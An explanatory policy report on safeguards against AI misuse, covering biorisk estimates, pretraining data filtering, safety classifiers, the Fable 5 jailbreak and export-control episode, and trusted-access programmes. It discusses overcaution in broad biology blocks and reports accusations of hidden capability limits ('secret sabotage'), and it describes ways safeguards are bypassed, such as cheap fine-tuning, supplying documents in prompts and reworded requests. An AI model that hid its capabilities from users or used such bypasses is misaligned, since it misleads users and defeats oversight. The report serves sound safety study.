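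Righetti then supposes that AI enables an extra 10% of science graduates to make a virus as complex as influenza, and also helps attackers plan. Without further safeguards, the annual chance of such an epidemic rises from 0.15% to 1.0%, and expected annual deaths rise from 2,000 to 14,000. The 90% range for the higher figure is 1,200 to 305,000. Six specialists and five forecasters with strong records reviewed the work and gave their own estimates. Their median for the same scenario was 8,000 deaths, with a similarly wide range.

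The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* also gives a rough estimate of what safeguards might achieve. It summarises forecasts by 46 experts in biology and biosecurity of the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people. The median expert put the risk at 0.3% in general and at 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus. With the same AI capability, the median forecast was 0.4% if developers protected their models against attempts to bypass safeguards and the law required companies that make synthetic DNA to screen customers and orders. Taken at face value, the drop from 1.25% to 0.4% would save at least 850 lives a year on average. But the 0.4% figure assumes both measures, so a developer cannot credit the whole benefit to limits on its model.

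The experts' forecasts may also be unreliable. Most of the participants thought AI would not match a top team of virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting until after 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute and its partner SecureBio found that OpenAI's o3 model had already done so by April 2025. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), a workshop report, concludes that because groups of experts disagree with each other, even human estimates are an uncertain standard for judging other methods.

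### Rare catastrophes and the average

The formula uses the average harm per misuse, and a few terrible events can account for nearly all of that average. In Righetti's scenario with more capable AI, such an epidemic would occur in about one year in 100, and the 14,000 expected deaths a year come from that one year. *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models* (Linder, Segal and colleagues, 2026) notes that a small fraction of attacks also causes a disproportionate share of the harm from cybercrime. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) warns insurers that rare, severe events could come to dominate expected losses from AI agents as well.

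Another invented example shows how badly experience can mislead a developer. Suppose that 999 misuses in every 1,000 each do as much harm as 1,000 legitimate uses do good, and the remaining one does ten million times as much harm as each of the others. The average harm is then about ten million, as in the earlier example. After 500 misuses, a developer would have a 61% chance of having seen no catastrophic one. If it had seen none, it would estimate the average harm at 1,000, and the product for misusers with no alternative would drop from 360 to 0.036. Several years without a catastrophic misuse are therefore weak evidence that a restriction is unnecessary.

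But this argument can support almost any restriction. Someone who wants to block a topic can imagine a disaster so large that even a tiny probability of it gives a large expected harm. A detailed threat profile offers some protection, because the developer has to name the actor, the route and the obstacles along it. A specialist can then object that the actor could never get the materials, or that the restricted help would make no difference at the step where most attempts fail.

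A risk threshold that caps the probability of a catastrophe also avoids averaging catastrophes with ordinary misuse. Koessler and colleagues cite American aviation rules, under which failures that would prevent a safe flight and landing should happen no more than once in a billion flight hours. But there are few past incidents of AI misuse to learn from, whereas aviation has long records of parts and flights. Koessler and colleagues therefore want estimates of AI risk to inform decisions without determining them.

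### Choosing a convenient threat

A developer that writes its own threat profile also has an interest in the result. Commey describes a company's private calculation as its profit minus the share of the harm it bears. If a company loses the full value of every wrongly blocked request but bears only a tenth of the harm from misuse, a restriction with a product of 3.6 has a product of only 0.36 in the company's own calculation. The company then has a reason to assume that misusers are rare or have many alternatives, or to choose a threat it can block without annoying many customers.

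Outsiders would struggle to detect such a choice. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* found that six of the twelve companies made no visible attempt to show that their thresholds and safeguards together keep the remaining risk acceptable. Anterola and colleagues warn that when thresholds are hard to compare or audit, a company can defend almost any release while appearing to meet the same commitments as its competitors.

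To stop companies from picking figures that favour release, Koessler and colleagues suggest that regulators check the estimates or require outside assessors. A company could also ask different people to assess different steps of an attack, which makes it harder for anyone to skew the overall estimate. Setting the acceptable level of risk before estimating the actual level would also help, because the company could not then adjust the limit to fit the result.

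The bias can also make restrictions too strict. Koessler and colleagues observed in 2024 that companies mostly asked whether a model could contribute to a disaster, without asking how likely that was. Even a model that could contribute may be unlikely to do so if attackers lack access to it or society has improved its defences.

### Why a rough number can still help

Even without explicit estimates, a developer that blocks a class of requests has in effect decided that the harm prevented outweighs the value lost, and one that allows them has decided the opposite. Righetti argues that putting numbers on these judgments reveals the premises on which experts disagree, and published an online calculator in which readers can replace the estimates with their own. Anthropic has partly moved towards making such judgments explicit. Since February 2026, its policy has called for regular Risk Reports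 in which the company explains whether it believes the benefits of its models justify the risks. According to GovAI, the reports cover both the overall risk and the risk that Anthropic's models add. In them, the company weighs the decision to develop or release a model, a broader question than whether one restriction prevents enough harm to justify the value lost.

Rough judgements can also guide decisions about single requests. Linder and colleagues worked with security practitioners to rate requests on five scales: how much of an attack the model would carry out, how harmful the attack could be, how much expertise the answer contains, how much it would help defenders, and how often legitimate users make such requests. Checking a company's code for common weaknesses contributes little to an attack, writing a program that exploits those weaknesses contributes much more, and finding targets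 online and running the program against them is nearly a complete attack.

The scales match several terms in the formula, but a developer can apply them without knowing how many criminals use its model. They also don't depend on what users say about their intentions. Linder and colleagues found that three leading models refused a request to steal passwords and erase the records, then complied when the same request had a different introduction. The method's main weakness is that an attacker can split a job into small requests that each look harmless.

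The closer the result is to 1, the more accurate the estimate has to be. Righetti's range runs from about 12 times below the central estimate to 22 times above it. If the products in the invented example were uncertain by the same factors, 360 would still be above 1 at the low end of its range, and 0.036 would still be below 1 at the high end. Only 3.6 could fall on either side of 1, because its range would run from about 0.3 to 79. A developer with that result would learn more from testing how much help misusers can get elsewhere than from making its classifier slightly more accurate.

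## Removing selected knowledge during training

A developer who decides that a restriction is worth its drawbacks can apply it earliest in the training data. A language model gains most of its knowledge during pretraining, when the developer trains it to predict text from a very large collection of documents. If the developer removes all papers on a dangerous technique from that collection, the model has little chance to learn it.

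Developers can also try to remove knowledge after training, using unlearning methods that adjust a model's parameters until it answers badly on a chosen subject. However, the knowledge tends to return when someone fine-tunes the model (trains it further on a smaller set of text). *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2026) reports that attackers could consistently undo earlier safeguards of this kind within several hundred fine-tuning steps, each of which is one update to the parameters.

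### From a threat profile to a filter

Suppose the threat profile describes someone with a science degree who wants to make a known biological weapon. A developer could turn that profile into a filter in five steps:

1. List the knowledge that this person lacks and that a model could supply.
2. Train a classifier on examples of documents that contain such knowledge and documents that don't.
3. Run the classifier over the training data and remove every document that scores above a chosen threshold.
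4. Train the model from scratch on what remains.
5. Test the model on the removed subject and on ordinary subjects, and compare it with a model trained on unfiltered data.

The profile matters most in the first step, because an expert team lacks different knowledge from a science graduate.

Researchers have mostly borrowed this list instead of deriving it from a profile. O'Brien and colleagues took their target from WMDP-Bio, a public multiple-choice test of knowledge related to biological weapons but fairly harmless in itself. They did not try to draw a line between acceptable and unacceptable knowledge, and they acknowledge that any such line leaves grey areas for attackers to exploit. Their filter therefore covers what the test's makers considered relevant, which may differ from what a particular attacker needs.

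### The Deep Ignorance study

O'Brien and colleagues, from the research group EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford, trained several language models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words).

The filter had two stages. In the first, another language model extracted technical terms from about 15,000 papers on the target subject, which produced a blocklist of 6,178 terms. About 92% of the training documents contained fewer than two of these terms and stayed in the training data. In the second stage, a small classifier classified the documents that the blocklist had flagged. Building and running both stages took less than 1% of the computation needed to train the model.

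The "strong" filter removed every document the blocklist flagged, without using the classifier. This removed 8.4% of documents from the main part of training and 9.4% from a final part that emphasised specialised, high-quality text. The "weak" filter worked the same way in the main part, but in the final part it used the classifier to decide which flagged documents to keep, so it removed only 5%.

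The table gives the scores that O'Brien and colleagues report. Guessing would score about 25% on either version of the biological test. In the completion version, the model rates each answer separately and cannot compare the choices.

| Training data | Biological test, multiple choice | Biological test, completion | Average of four general tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 43.0% | 36.3% | 56.1% |
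| Strong filter | 35.4% | 24.4% | 55.5% |
| Weak filter | 34.0% | 26.8% | 57.9% |

With the strong filter, the model scored no better than guessing on the completion version of the test but about ten points above guessing on the multiple-choice version. That gap could reflect either leftover knowledge or skill at spotting likely answers. The original test was easy to game, since always choosing the longest answer scored 46%. O'Brien and colleagues dropped questions that other models could answer from the choices alone, but some clues may have remained.

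General ability hardly changed, although the filter's blocklist was crude. On a set of documents that included ordinary web pages, the blocklist caught 98% of the target documents, but more than half of the documents it flagged were not targets. A published sample of the terms includes "bioinformatics" and "inactivated vaccine", so the strong filter would discard any article that mentioned both. Standard tests might not detect the loss of such articles, and O'Brien and colleagues warn that removing so much data may affect a model in unpredictable ways.

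They then simulated an attacker who has the parameters by fine-tuning the models for 10,000 steps on about 300 million tokens of scientific text from the removed subject. The filtered models resisted this more than ten times as well as models with the best safeguards added after training. Harmless fine-tuning made no difference to the filtered models, but training on ordinary encyclopedia text soon weakened circuit breaking, a technique that scrambles a model's internal processing when a forbidden subject comes up.

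This is a large improvement on a weak starting point. O'Brien and colleagues concede that 10,000 steps is not many, since anyone who can run 100 could almost certainly run thousands. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) estimate that reversing the safeguard would cost less than $100 in computation. O'Brien and colleagues expect the shortage of good data to be a bigger obstacle than computation, because the WMDP tests and datasets cost more than $200,000 to make. If so, the filter would hold back an attacker who lacks either the machine-learning skill or the right documents, but not one who has both.

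Filtering also failed to stop models from using harmful information supplied in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues had another AI model write 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers. When they included the relevant abstract with each question, the filtered models answered well, as the unfiltered one did. Adding circuit breaking to a filtered model prevented this, but no combination of defences withstood an attack that combined fine-tuning with supplied abstracts.

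Many AI systems can now search the web, so this weakness matters even when the attacker has only a chat window. O'Brien and colleagues reply that the uplift is limited, because someone who can find a document through a search tool could read it without the model. This argument is stronger for experts than for beginners, who may also need the document explained. Filtering out biology papers leaves a model's general skill at explaining intact.

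### What Anthropic's 33% measures

Anthropic ran a similar experiment with knowledge about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, assuming the threat came from malicious people with basic technical backgrounds. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) report that filtering the pretraining data reduced performance on a test of harmful knowledge by 33% "relative compared to a random baseline".

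The test was multiple choice, so guessing would score 25%. The model trained on unfiltered data scored 33.7%, and the one trained on filtered data scored 30.8%. The score fell by about 9%, but the margin above guessing fell by a third, from 8.7 points to 5.8. The strong filter in the Deep Ignorance study removed about 42% of that margin on multiple-choice questions and all of it on completion questions. The two studies used different models and questions, so these figures don't establish which filter was better.

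The filtered model showed no significant drop on the tests of ordinary ability. But the unfiltered model had little knowledge of the dangerous subject to begin with, and Chen and colleagues did not test whether fine-tuning could restore what the filter had removed. The result is evidence that a developer can separate some harmful material from useful material. It is much weaker evidence that the strongest models would lose a third of their dangerous knowledge, or that the loss would last.

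The experiment also showed that a classifier's accuracy on test documents may not predict how well a filter works. Chen and colleagues built several classifiers and tested them on documents written by AI models. The most accurate was a large language model instructed to look for harmful content. It was too expensive to run on all the training data, so they used it only to recheck documents flagged by a smaller classifier. Models trained on data filtered this way did slightly better on the dangerous questions than models trained on unfiltered data. Chen and colleagues suspect that real training documents differ too much from the AI-written ones. A developer may therefore have to train a model to find out whether its filter works.

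The threshold in step three also matters. Chen and colleagues found that a filter that removed too much mainly damaged knowledge of ordinary chemistry and biology.

### Filtering by token

Removing whole documents wastes data. A news report about a war may contain two sentences on how a disease spreads, and a document filter has to keep or discard the whole report. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) filtered individual tokens instead. In one version, the model could read the unwanted tokens but did not learn to predict them. In the other, a blank marker replaced them.

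Rathi and Radford tried to remove medicine while keeping biology, because their models, which had between 61 million and 1.8 billion parameters, were too small to show dangerous abilities. With the blank marker, the largest model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about one seven-thousandth of the computation. With document filtering, the fraction was about one-thirtieth. The filtered models scored close to chance on two sets of medical exam questions, while their results in other subjects barely changed, apart from a slight loss in biology.

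Token filtering was also harder for an attacker to undo. For the largest model, restoring medical ability took about 13 times as much fine-tuning text after token filtering as after a leading unlearning method. After document filtering, it took only 1.5 times as much as after unlearning, a far smaller advantage than O'Brien and colleagues found over circuit breaking. The durability a filter adds evidently depends on the model, the subject and the safeguard it is compared with.

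Medicine is an easy test for filtering because it is a broad subject with its own vocabulary. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) concludes that filtering seems to work better for broad domains of knowledge than for narrower behaviours. O'Brien and colleagues found that filtering did not reliably prevent toxic language, and they suspect that such behaviour doesn't depend on precise facts found in a small share of documents. Filtering therefore suits a threat profile based on attackers who lack scientific knowledge better than one based on fraud or harassment.

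Rathi and Radford also found that filtering had a larger effect on larger models. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) reports the same trend in models of up to 5 billion parameters. If the trend continues, filtering would limit the largest models most, but nobody has published such a comparison at the scale of a leading commercial model.

Rathi and Radford found that a model filtered by token removal could still learn to refuse questions about the removed subject. After training to refuse medical questions, the filtered model refused them about twice as often as the unfiltered one. But the filtered models were poor at telling neurology from infectious disease, so a developer could not rely on them if it later wanted to allow one and refuse the other.

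The newest work, *DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026), combines filtering with active suppression. Glarou and Jaggi trained models on filtered text and periodically adjusted their parameters during training to worsen their predictions of medical text. At 1 billion parameters, fine-tuning the model to predict medical text as well as one trained on unfiltered text took more than 20 times as much text as it did after filtering alone.

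### Evo 2 and the missing viruses

Some AI models learn from DNA or protein sequences instead of text. They can predict what a mutation will do, and some can propose new sequences. Developers typically publish the parameters of these models, so they cannot rely on a classifier around the model. Their usual safeguard has become leaving some data out of training.

The best-known case is Evo 2, a model trained on DNA, whose developers left out the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes (organisms whose cells have a nucleus, including all animals and plants). They did not want an open model to spread the ability to manipulate and design viruses that cause disease in humans, according to a statement quoted in *Open-weight genome language model safeguards* (Black, Hanke and colleagues, 2025). The filter was much broader than that threat, since it also removed viruses that infect only plants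 or insects. The developers of ESM3-open, a protein model, removed viral sequences as well as sequences from an official list of dangerous agents and toxins.

Black and colleagues later found that further training could partly restore what Evo 2 lacked. They measured how well the model could predict which mutations would help an unfamiliar virus evade immunity, on a scale where chance is 0.5 and a perfect score is 1. The original model did no better than chance, and the retrained one scored 0.59. An existing specialist tool scored 0.8, so the retrained model offered an attacker little new on this task. Black and colleagues caution that one general model might help with many other tasks, and they did not test whether the retrained model could design sequences. They also note that limiting such models may slow vaccine design.

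Wei, Che and colleagues (2025), in *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models*, found that ability returned quickly for close relatives of the viruses used in retraining, but only weakly, or not at all, for more distant groups. They also found useful signals about viruses inside Evo 2 before any retraining. Leaving virus data out of the original training had lowered the model's visible performance without fully removing what it could infer from other organisms.

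These tests could not measure how much ability the exclusion had removed, because there was no unfiltered Evo 2 for comparison. To make that comparison, Maiwald and colleagues trained their own protein models, with 8 million to 3 billion parameters, on data with and without viral proteins. Filtering made the models worse at predicting viral proteins and left their performance on other proteins nearly unchanged. The effect was greater in larger models. But further training restored the lost performance for less than $80 in computation, even for the largest model. That price excludes the cost of finding suitable data, most of which is public.

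An average over all viruses hid large differences between families. In one of the largest filtered models, about 78% of the lost ability to predict viral sequences came from retroviruses, the family that includes HIV. On a separate test of the effects of mutations, performance on the influenza family hardly fell. A developer guarding against pandemic influenza could therefore see a good overall result but have little protection against it.

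Maiwald and colleagues also compared filters of different breadth. In models with 650 million parameters, the broadest filter removed 42 times as many sequences as one limited to viruses that infect humans, but it worsened predictions of viral proteins only 1.6 times as much. Narrower filters mostly affected the families they removed, so a developer that has identified the dangerous viruses can keep the rest of the biological data. If the developer removes the wrong families, the model learns the dangerous one almost as well as it would have without a filter.

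Nobody can reliably convert these measurements of prediction into a risk of attack. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* concludes that leaving out data slows or deters attackers but does not fully block them, and warns that language models can help people remove such safeguards. A threat profile that assumes attackers lack machine-learning skill could therefore become outdated even if the filtered model never changes.

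### A threat profile fixed at training time

Filtering the training data builds the developer's view of the threat into the model. This makes the restriction harder for an attacker to undo than one added after training, but it also commits the developer to the choice. Removing too much knowledge and removing too little are not equally hard to correct.

A developer may find out after training that attackers want knowledge the filter left in. It can try unlearning, which fine-tuning easily reverses, or block requests if the model runs on its own servers. To remove the knowledge as thoroughly as filtering would have, it has to train the model again. In the Deep Ignorance study, the filter took less than 1% of the computation, so revising the filter's list would take little computation, but retraining would take about as much as training the first model. If people have already downloaded the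 parameters, the developer cannot correct their copies.

Restoring knowledge is easier, because a developer can fine-tune the model on the missing documents just as an attacker would. For the same reason, making a filter more durable also makes its mistakes harder to correct. If suppression during training forces an attacker to use 20 times as much text to restore a subject, a developer that removed too much needs that much text too. Restoring the knowledge also gives it to everyone who uses that version of the model, so a developer needs at least two versions to give vaccine researchers knowledge that it withholds from the public.

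O'Brien and colleagues suggest using the weakness they found. A developer could keep a filtered model on its own servers and give it access to a database of dual-use documents only when a trusted user asks. The developer could then correct the restriction by editing the database or the list of users.

*Mark, Don't Erase* (2026) describes a method that keeps the knowledge inside the model. The developer trains the model to answer hazardous questions only when a special marker is present, and to refuse otherwise. The developer's software adds the marker, and users cannot insert it. The developer can therefore change access easily, but the method, like a classifier, protects a model only while it stays on the developer's servers.

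Roland and colleagues try to produce several versions of a model from a single training run while making removed knowledge as hard to restore as it is after filtering. Their method directs most of what the model learns about each sensitive subject into a separate module that can be removed. They tested it on virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a rare programming language, using models with 800 million parameters. Switching off a module had nearly the same effect as filtering its subject out of the training data, and training five versions took about as much compute as training one. The removed abilities were also harder to restore by fine-tuning than abilities removed by unlearning, although the test used only about half a million tokens, compared with 300 million in the Deep Ignorance study.

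With such modules, a developer could give a vetted laboratory access to the virology module but not the nuclear physics one, and could change that access later without retraining. The developer would still have to decide before training which subjects get a module, so knowledge whose danger nobody had foreseen would remain in the part of the model that every user shares.

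## Blocking requests and vetting users

A developer can correct a restriction much faster by leaving the knowledge in the model and deciding request by request what the model may answer. Anthropic changed the classifiers around Fable 5 twice within two months of its release in June 2026, once to block more and once to block less, without retraining the model. However, the model keeps the dangerous ability, so the restriction depends on how well the classifier judges each request and how much the developer knows about who is asking.

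### Where a classifier draws the line

A safety classifier typically scores each request on how likely it is to belong to the restricted class, and the developer chooses the score at which blocking starts. No score separates harmful dual-use requests from harmless ones, because a company checking its own software for flaws and an attacker looking for a way in may send the same request.

Suppose a model receives 100,000 requests about computer security, of which 100 are harmful. The table uses invented numbers to show what happens as the developer lowers the score at which the classifier blocks a request.

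| Blocking starts at | Harmful requests caught | Legitimate requests blocked | Extra legitimate blocks per extra harmful request caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 70 | 500 | 7 |
| 0.5 | 90 | 5,000 | 225 |
| 0.2 | 98 | 20,000 | 1,875 |

Catching each additional harmful request requires more wrong blocks than the one before, because the easy cases are caught first. The last step makes sense only if stopping one more harmful request outweighs 1,875 wrong blocks. A developer worried about stolen passwords might stop at a threshold of 0.5, while one worried about a pandemic might go to 0.2 or lower.

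Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a safety margin for Fable 5 that is much larger than in any of the company's earlier launches, so a request must look very clearly safe to get through. The margin also limits the harm from some jailbreaks, which are prompting methods that get past a model's safeguards. A weak jailbreak may unlock only requests inside the margin, which are unlikely to do harm. Anthropic worries more about a narrow jailbreak that reaches one harmful behaviour, and most about a universal one that unlocks a whole class of them.

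A developer can also set a wider margin if blocked users still get a useful answer. At launch, when Fable 5's classifiers flagged a request, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered instead, and the user saw a notice. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reported that Opus 4.8 lacks the reasoning ability to complete the high-risk requests. A student whose harmless question was wrongly flagged still got a decent answer, so Anthropic could tolerate more wrong blocks than if the model had refused.

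Moving the classifier's boundary reduces one kind of error but increases the other. To reduce both, the developer has to improve the classifier's ability to tell requests apart, which takes new training examples, testing and time. Anthropic chose to release Fable 5 before finishing that work. In its early data, fewer than 5% of sessions fell back to Opus 4.8. That average gives little information about which users were most affected, since it combines a biologist who triggered the classifier all day with a novelist who never did.

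### Four kinds of cyber request

Anthropic sorts requests about computer security into four categories, according to how much they offer attackers compared with defenders.

| Category | Two examples | Anthropic's reason | Intended treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Writing ransomware; sabotaging a water or power system | Attackers gain far more than defenders, and the potential harm is high | Block all |
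| High-risk dual use | Writing an exploit (code that takes advantage of a flaw); testing the security of industrial control systems | Security professionals do this work daily, but it imitates an attack, so its legitimacy depends on who does it and with what authorisation | Block until Anthropic can limit access to people it knows to be trustworthy |
| Low-risk dual use | Scanning publicly accessible systems; finding flaws that other models can already find | Use tends towards defence | Allow many, but block a large share as a safety margin |
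| Benign use | Debugging code; analysing a system's logs | The work improves security and offers little or no chance of abuse | Allow, apart from errors |

Anthropic defines the categories by task, but its reasons for them refer to the people who carry out those tasks. It prohibits some techniques that it concedes are part of defenders' regular work, such as evading antivirus software, because they can do great harm and are common in real attacks. It treats taking malicious software apart to see how it works as benign, but prohibits debugging it. An analyst and a criminal could submit the same program, and the classifier would have to tell them apart by the wording of their requests.

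The line on finding vulnerabilities is the most unusual, because it depends on what other companies' models can do. Anthropic wants Fable 5 to find ordinary flaws, since defenders need to know what to fix and generally gain more from the knowledge than attackers do. It tries to block only what it calls high-uplift finding, which means finding flaws that other widely available models would miss, so the line should move whenever a rival releases a better model.

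The rule is hard to apply because a request to check a file looks the same whether the file contains an obvious mistake or a flaw that only a leading expert would notice. Anthropic's classifiers also examine the model's output, which helps, but applying the rule still requires keeping track of what every other model can find.

These classifiers do not cover fraud without malicious software, cheating in games or cryptocurrency theft. Separate classifiers cover some of these activities, and Anthropic does not consider others harmful.

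### Why Anthropic withdrew Fable 5

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which is the same underlying model with fewer safeguards. Mythos 5 went to a small group of partners in Project Glasswing, a programme that gives defenders and makers of critical software early access to Anthropic's strongest models. On 12 June the US government placed both models under export controls, which required Anthropic to restrict access by foreign nationals, including those living in the United States. The company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. Willison (2026), a software developer, was testing the connection with a script that evening and lost access at 9:59 p.m. Eastern time.

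The government had learned of a report by Amazon researchers who had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. With their prompts, the model identified several software vulnerabilities and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. In a statement that Willison quotes, Anthropic described the method as essentially asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws, and complained that it had received only verbal evidence.

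Anthropic then gave the same tasks to other models. Many less capable ones, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested, including its small model Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. The bypass therefore gave attackers almost nothing they couldn't already get elsewhere. This is Anthropic's own account, and the company had an interest in showing that the bypass was minor, but it named the models, so others can repeat the comparison.

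Working closely with the government, Anthropic nevertheless trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. Some American organisations regained access to Mythos 5 on 26 June. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. The classifier also flagged harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. By the company's own measurements, programmers put up with more interruptions so that Fable 5 would withhold something much weaker models would provide. The classifier's main benefit may have been that it helped get the model back into use.

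The episode left Anthropic and the government without an agreed way to judge how serious a jailbreak is, and Anthropic has since drafted a severity scale with several partners. The order also shows that limiting access by actor is crude when the developer doesn't know who its users are. A rule based on nationality would have excluded a hospital's security staff in Lyon but admitted a criminal in Ohio. Stokel-Walker (2026) observed in *US Limits on Anthropic Fable AI Could Hurt Cybersecurity* that the same tools can help both defenders and attackers. Both groups were without this tool for nearly three weeks.

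### Biology after the August revision

Anthropic blocked only a narrow selection of questions related to biological weapons for earlier models, but it blocked almost all biology questions for Fable 5. It no longer trusted the narrow selection, partly because it had become concerned about well-resourced attackers seeking help with very risky research, and partly because its models had become better at real scientific work.

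In one test, models had to predict how a genetic change would affect the assembly of the outer shell of adeno-associated viruses, small viruses that researchers use to deliver gene therapies. Anthropic had not trained its Mythos-class models for this task, but they did better than sophisticated models built specifically for proteins. Companies need such predictions to develop gene therapies, and someone designing a dangerous virus might need them too.

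The blocks are broad largely because the assumed attacker has changed. A block aimed at a well-resourced team also interrupts pharmaceutical companies working on the same advanced problems. Legitimate research can look alarming even to a specialist. Makers of live vaccines, for example, have to grow the pathogen they want to protect people against, and Anthropic mentions captopril, a blood pressure drug that scientists developed by isolating toxic components of snake venom.

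In August Anthropic narrowed the block. It added detailed exemptions for harmless uses to the classifier's rules, asked experts inside and outside the company for comments, and retrained the classifier on new data produced from the revised rules. In the company's tests, biology-related fallbacks dropped by about 85%. Patients and students gained most, and healthcare professionals could get more help with clinical work. Virology, toxicology and molecular design remained restricted, and Anthropic acknowledged that Fable 5 was not yet usable for professional biology research or drug development.

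The effect differed greatly between products. *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1* (2026), by the life-sciences consultancy IntuitionLabs, quotes Anthropic's figures showing that total fallbacks fell by about 67% on Claude.ai, the ordinary chat service, but by only 17% in Claude Code, a tool for programmers. If biology fallbacks fell by 85% in both and the others stayed constant, biology had caused nearly four in five fallbacks on Claude.ai and one in five in Claude Code. Most people who ran into Fable 5's limits on Claude.ai were evidently asking about health or science.

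Fallbacks can drop because a classifier has improved or because the score at which blocking starts has been raised, which lets more harmful requests through. Anthropic reports checking that the new classifier still generally catches harmful and dual-use research content, but the announcement does not include a miss rate. Outsiders need both the change in fallbacks and the miss rate to tell a better classifier from a more lenient one.

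### Complaints about blocked work

At launch, Anthropic said it expected the limits to annoy people. It argued that waiting for researchers to refine the classifiers would have delayed general access by weeks or months, while broad limits let everyone outside the restricted fields use the model immediately. It also argued that misuse in biology could be catastrophic, and that this risk justified wrongly blocking many requests in the meantime.

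The first argument applies to an accountant or a web designer, who would otherwise have waited for no reason. It barely applies to a virologist, because for them a model that diverts every question about viruses is hardly different from an unreleased one. The second argument does apply to the virologist, but only if the threat profile is right and the blocked requests are ones attackers would need.

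OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* also acknowledges that the company's standard safeguards can create "high friction" for some researchers with beneficial aims, and attributes this to putting safety first in dual-use cases.

Another complaint was about limits that users could not see. The day after the launch, Goldman (2026) reported in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* that AI researchers and developers had accused Anthropic of "secret sabotage", and that the company was retreating. Researchers at least know that an answer came from a weaker model when the fallback is visible, but if the limit is hidden, they may blame their method or publish a poor result without knowing why it was poor.

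Even visible fallbacks can complicate research. IntuitionLabs notes that the classifiers also scan connected files and search results, so a user can trigger a block without typing anything suspicious. When the chat service switches a conversation to the weaker model, it stays there until the user changes it back. Users can instead set the conversation to pause at a block, which suits a laboratory that needs to know which model produced each answer.

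### Limits that depend on who asks

A classifier that uses only the text of a request has to treat an analyst and a criminal the same way if they send the same request. Trusted access avoids this by also vetting the user.

In computer security, the argument for this is that it gives defenders time. *Asymmetry by Design* (2025), from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, an American think tank, calls the strategy differential access. It proposes three approaches for increasingly dangerous abilities: promoting access, managing access, and denying access by default. All three, including the strictest, give defenders priority so that they can prepare before attackers get similar abilities. Commey's model of withheld systems, in which defenders take longer than sophisticated attackers to find a substitute, supports the same approach.

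Early access helps defenders only if they use the extra time. When a software maker publishes a fix, attackers can sometimes work out the flaw from it and attack everyone who has not installed the update. A large bank may update within days but a small clinic may take months, so early access could leave the clinic worse off for a while, even though the software has improved. Extra time helps even less in biology, because developing a vaccine takes far longer than repairing a program. The case for trusted access there has to rest mainly on the value of the research it makes possible.

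OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber is more finely graded. In April 2026, OpenAI was expanding it to thousands of verified individuals and hundreds of teams that defend critical software (*Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense*, 2026). OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) describes three levels of access and shows how the same request is handled at each.

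The example is a published flaw in React, a widely used tool for building websites. The default model declines to write a working exploit and offers safer help, such as a program that checks whether a website runs an affected version. For a verified defender, the same model writes the exploit and a vulnerable server to test it on, but declines to run the exploit against a live website. GPT-5.5-Cyber, which OpenAI gives to a smaller group under closer checks, carries out the attack and retrieves information from the test server.

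OpenAI trained GPT-5.5-Cyber mainly to refuse less than GPT-5.5, and does not intend it to be much more capable. Which requests are allowed therefore depends partly on the model's training and partly on the classifiers around it. At the middle level, safeguards still block activities such as stealing passwords and attacking other people's systems. But a live website looks much the same to the model whether or not the user has permission to attack it. OpenAI expects to widen access as it gets better at verifying users and confining them to approved work.

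Anthropic runs two programmes, one for each restricted field. It originally planned to lift only the cyber safeguards for security partners and only the biology and chemistry safeguards for biologists. This plan limits access by need as well as by threat, because even a trustworthy biologist has no need for exploits.

The Cyber Verification Program covers the security field. Anthropic states that, for its Opus and Sonnet models, an ordinary application to the programme cannot unlock prohibited uses such as writing ransomware. Companies draw the line between prohibited and high-risk work differently. Anthropic classes persistence (keeping access to a system after breaking in) as high-risk dual use for Fable 5, while OpenAI lists it among the malicious activities it still blocks for verified defenders at the middle level.

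The Life Sciences Verification Program gives professionals access to Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models with safeguards that permit more biology work. By late August, Anthropic had enrolled only its first participants in access to Mythos-class models, which it was developing with the US government, and other biology and chemistry researchers still had to use Opus. OpenAI's equivalent accepts only select institutions that already have a service agreement with the company, and it considers their biosafety and security controls before granting access.

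*Know Your Scientist* (2026) proposes a scheme modelled on the checks that banks run on their customers. An AI developer could rely on universities and companies, which already vet researchers when they hire them and when they review the safety and ethics of experiments. The scheme would also monitor the model's outputs and each user's behaviour over time. Monitoring could catch a vetted researcher who drifts into misuse, and the identity check would show who was responsible.

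Such vetting works best against attackers with the fewest resources. A lone beginner has no laboratory to vouch for them, but a state weapons programme can apply through a respectable institute that employs published researchers, or steal a verified user's account. OpenAI makes theft harder by requiring members who use its most permissive models to secure their accounts against phishing. Vetting also creates a problem for honest researchers, since a freelance security specialist or a scientist at a small foreign university may pose no danger but be unable to prove it. OpenAI reduces this problem in computer security by verifying individual defenders, but its life sciences programme does not reduce it.

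### The limits under Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2

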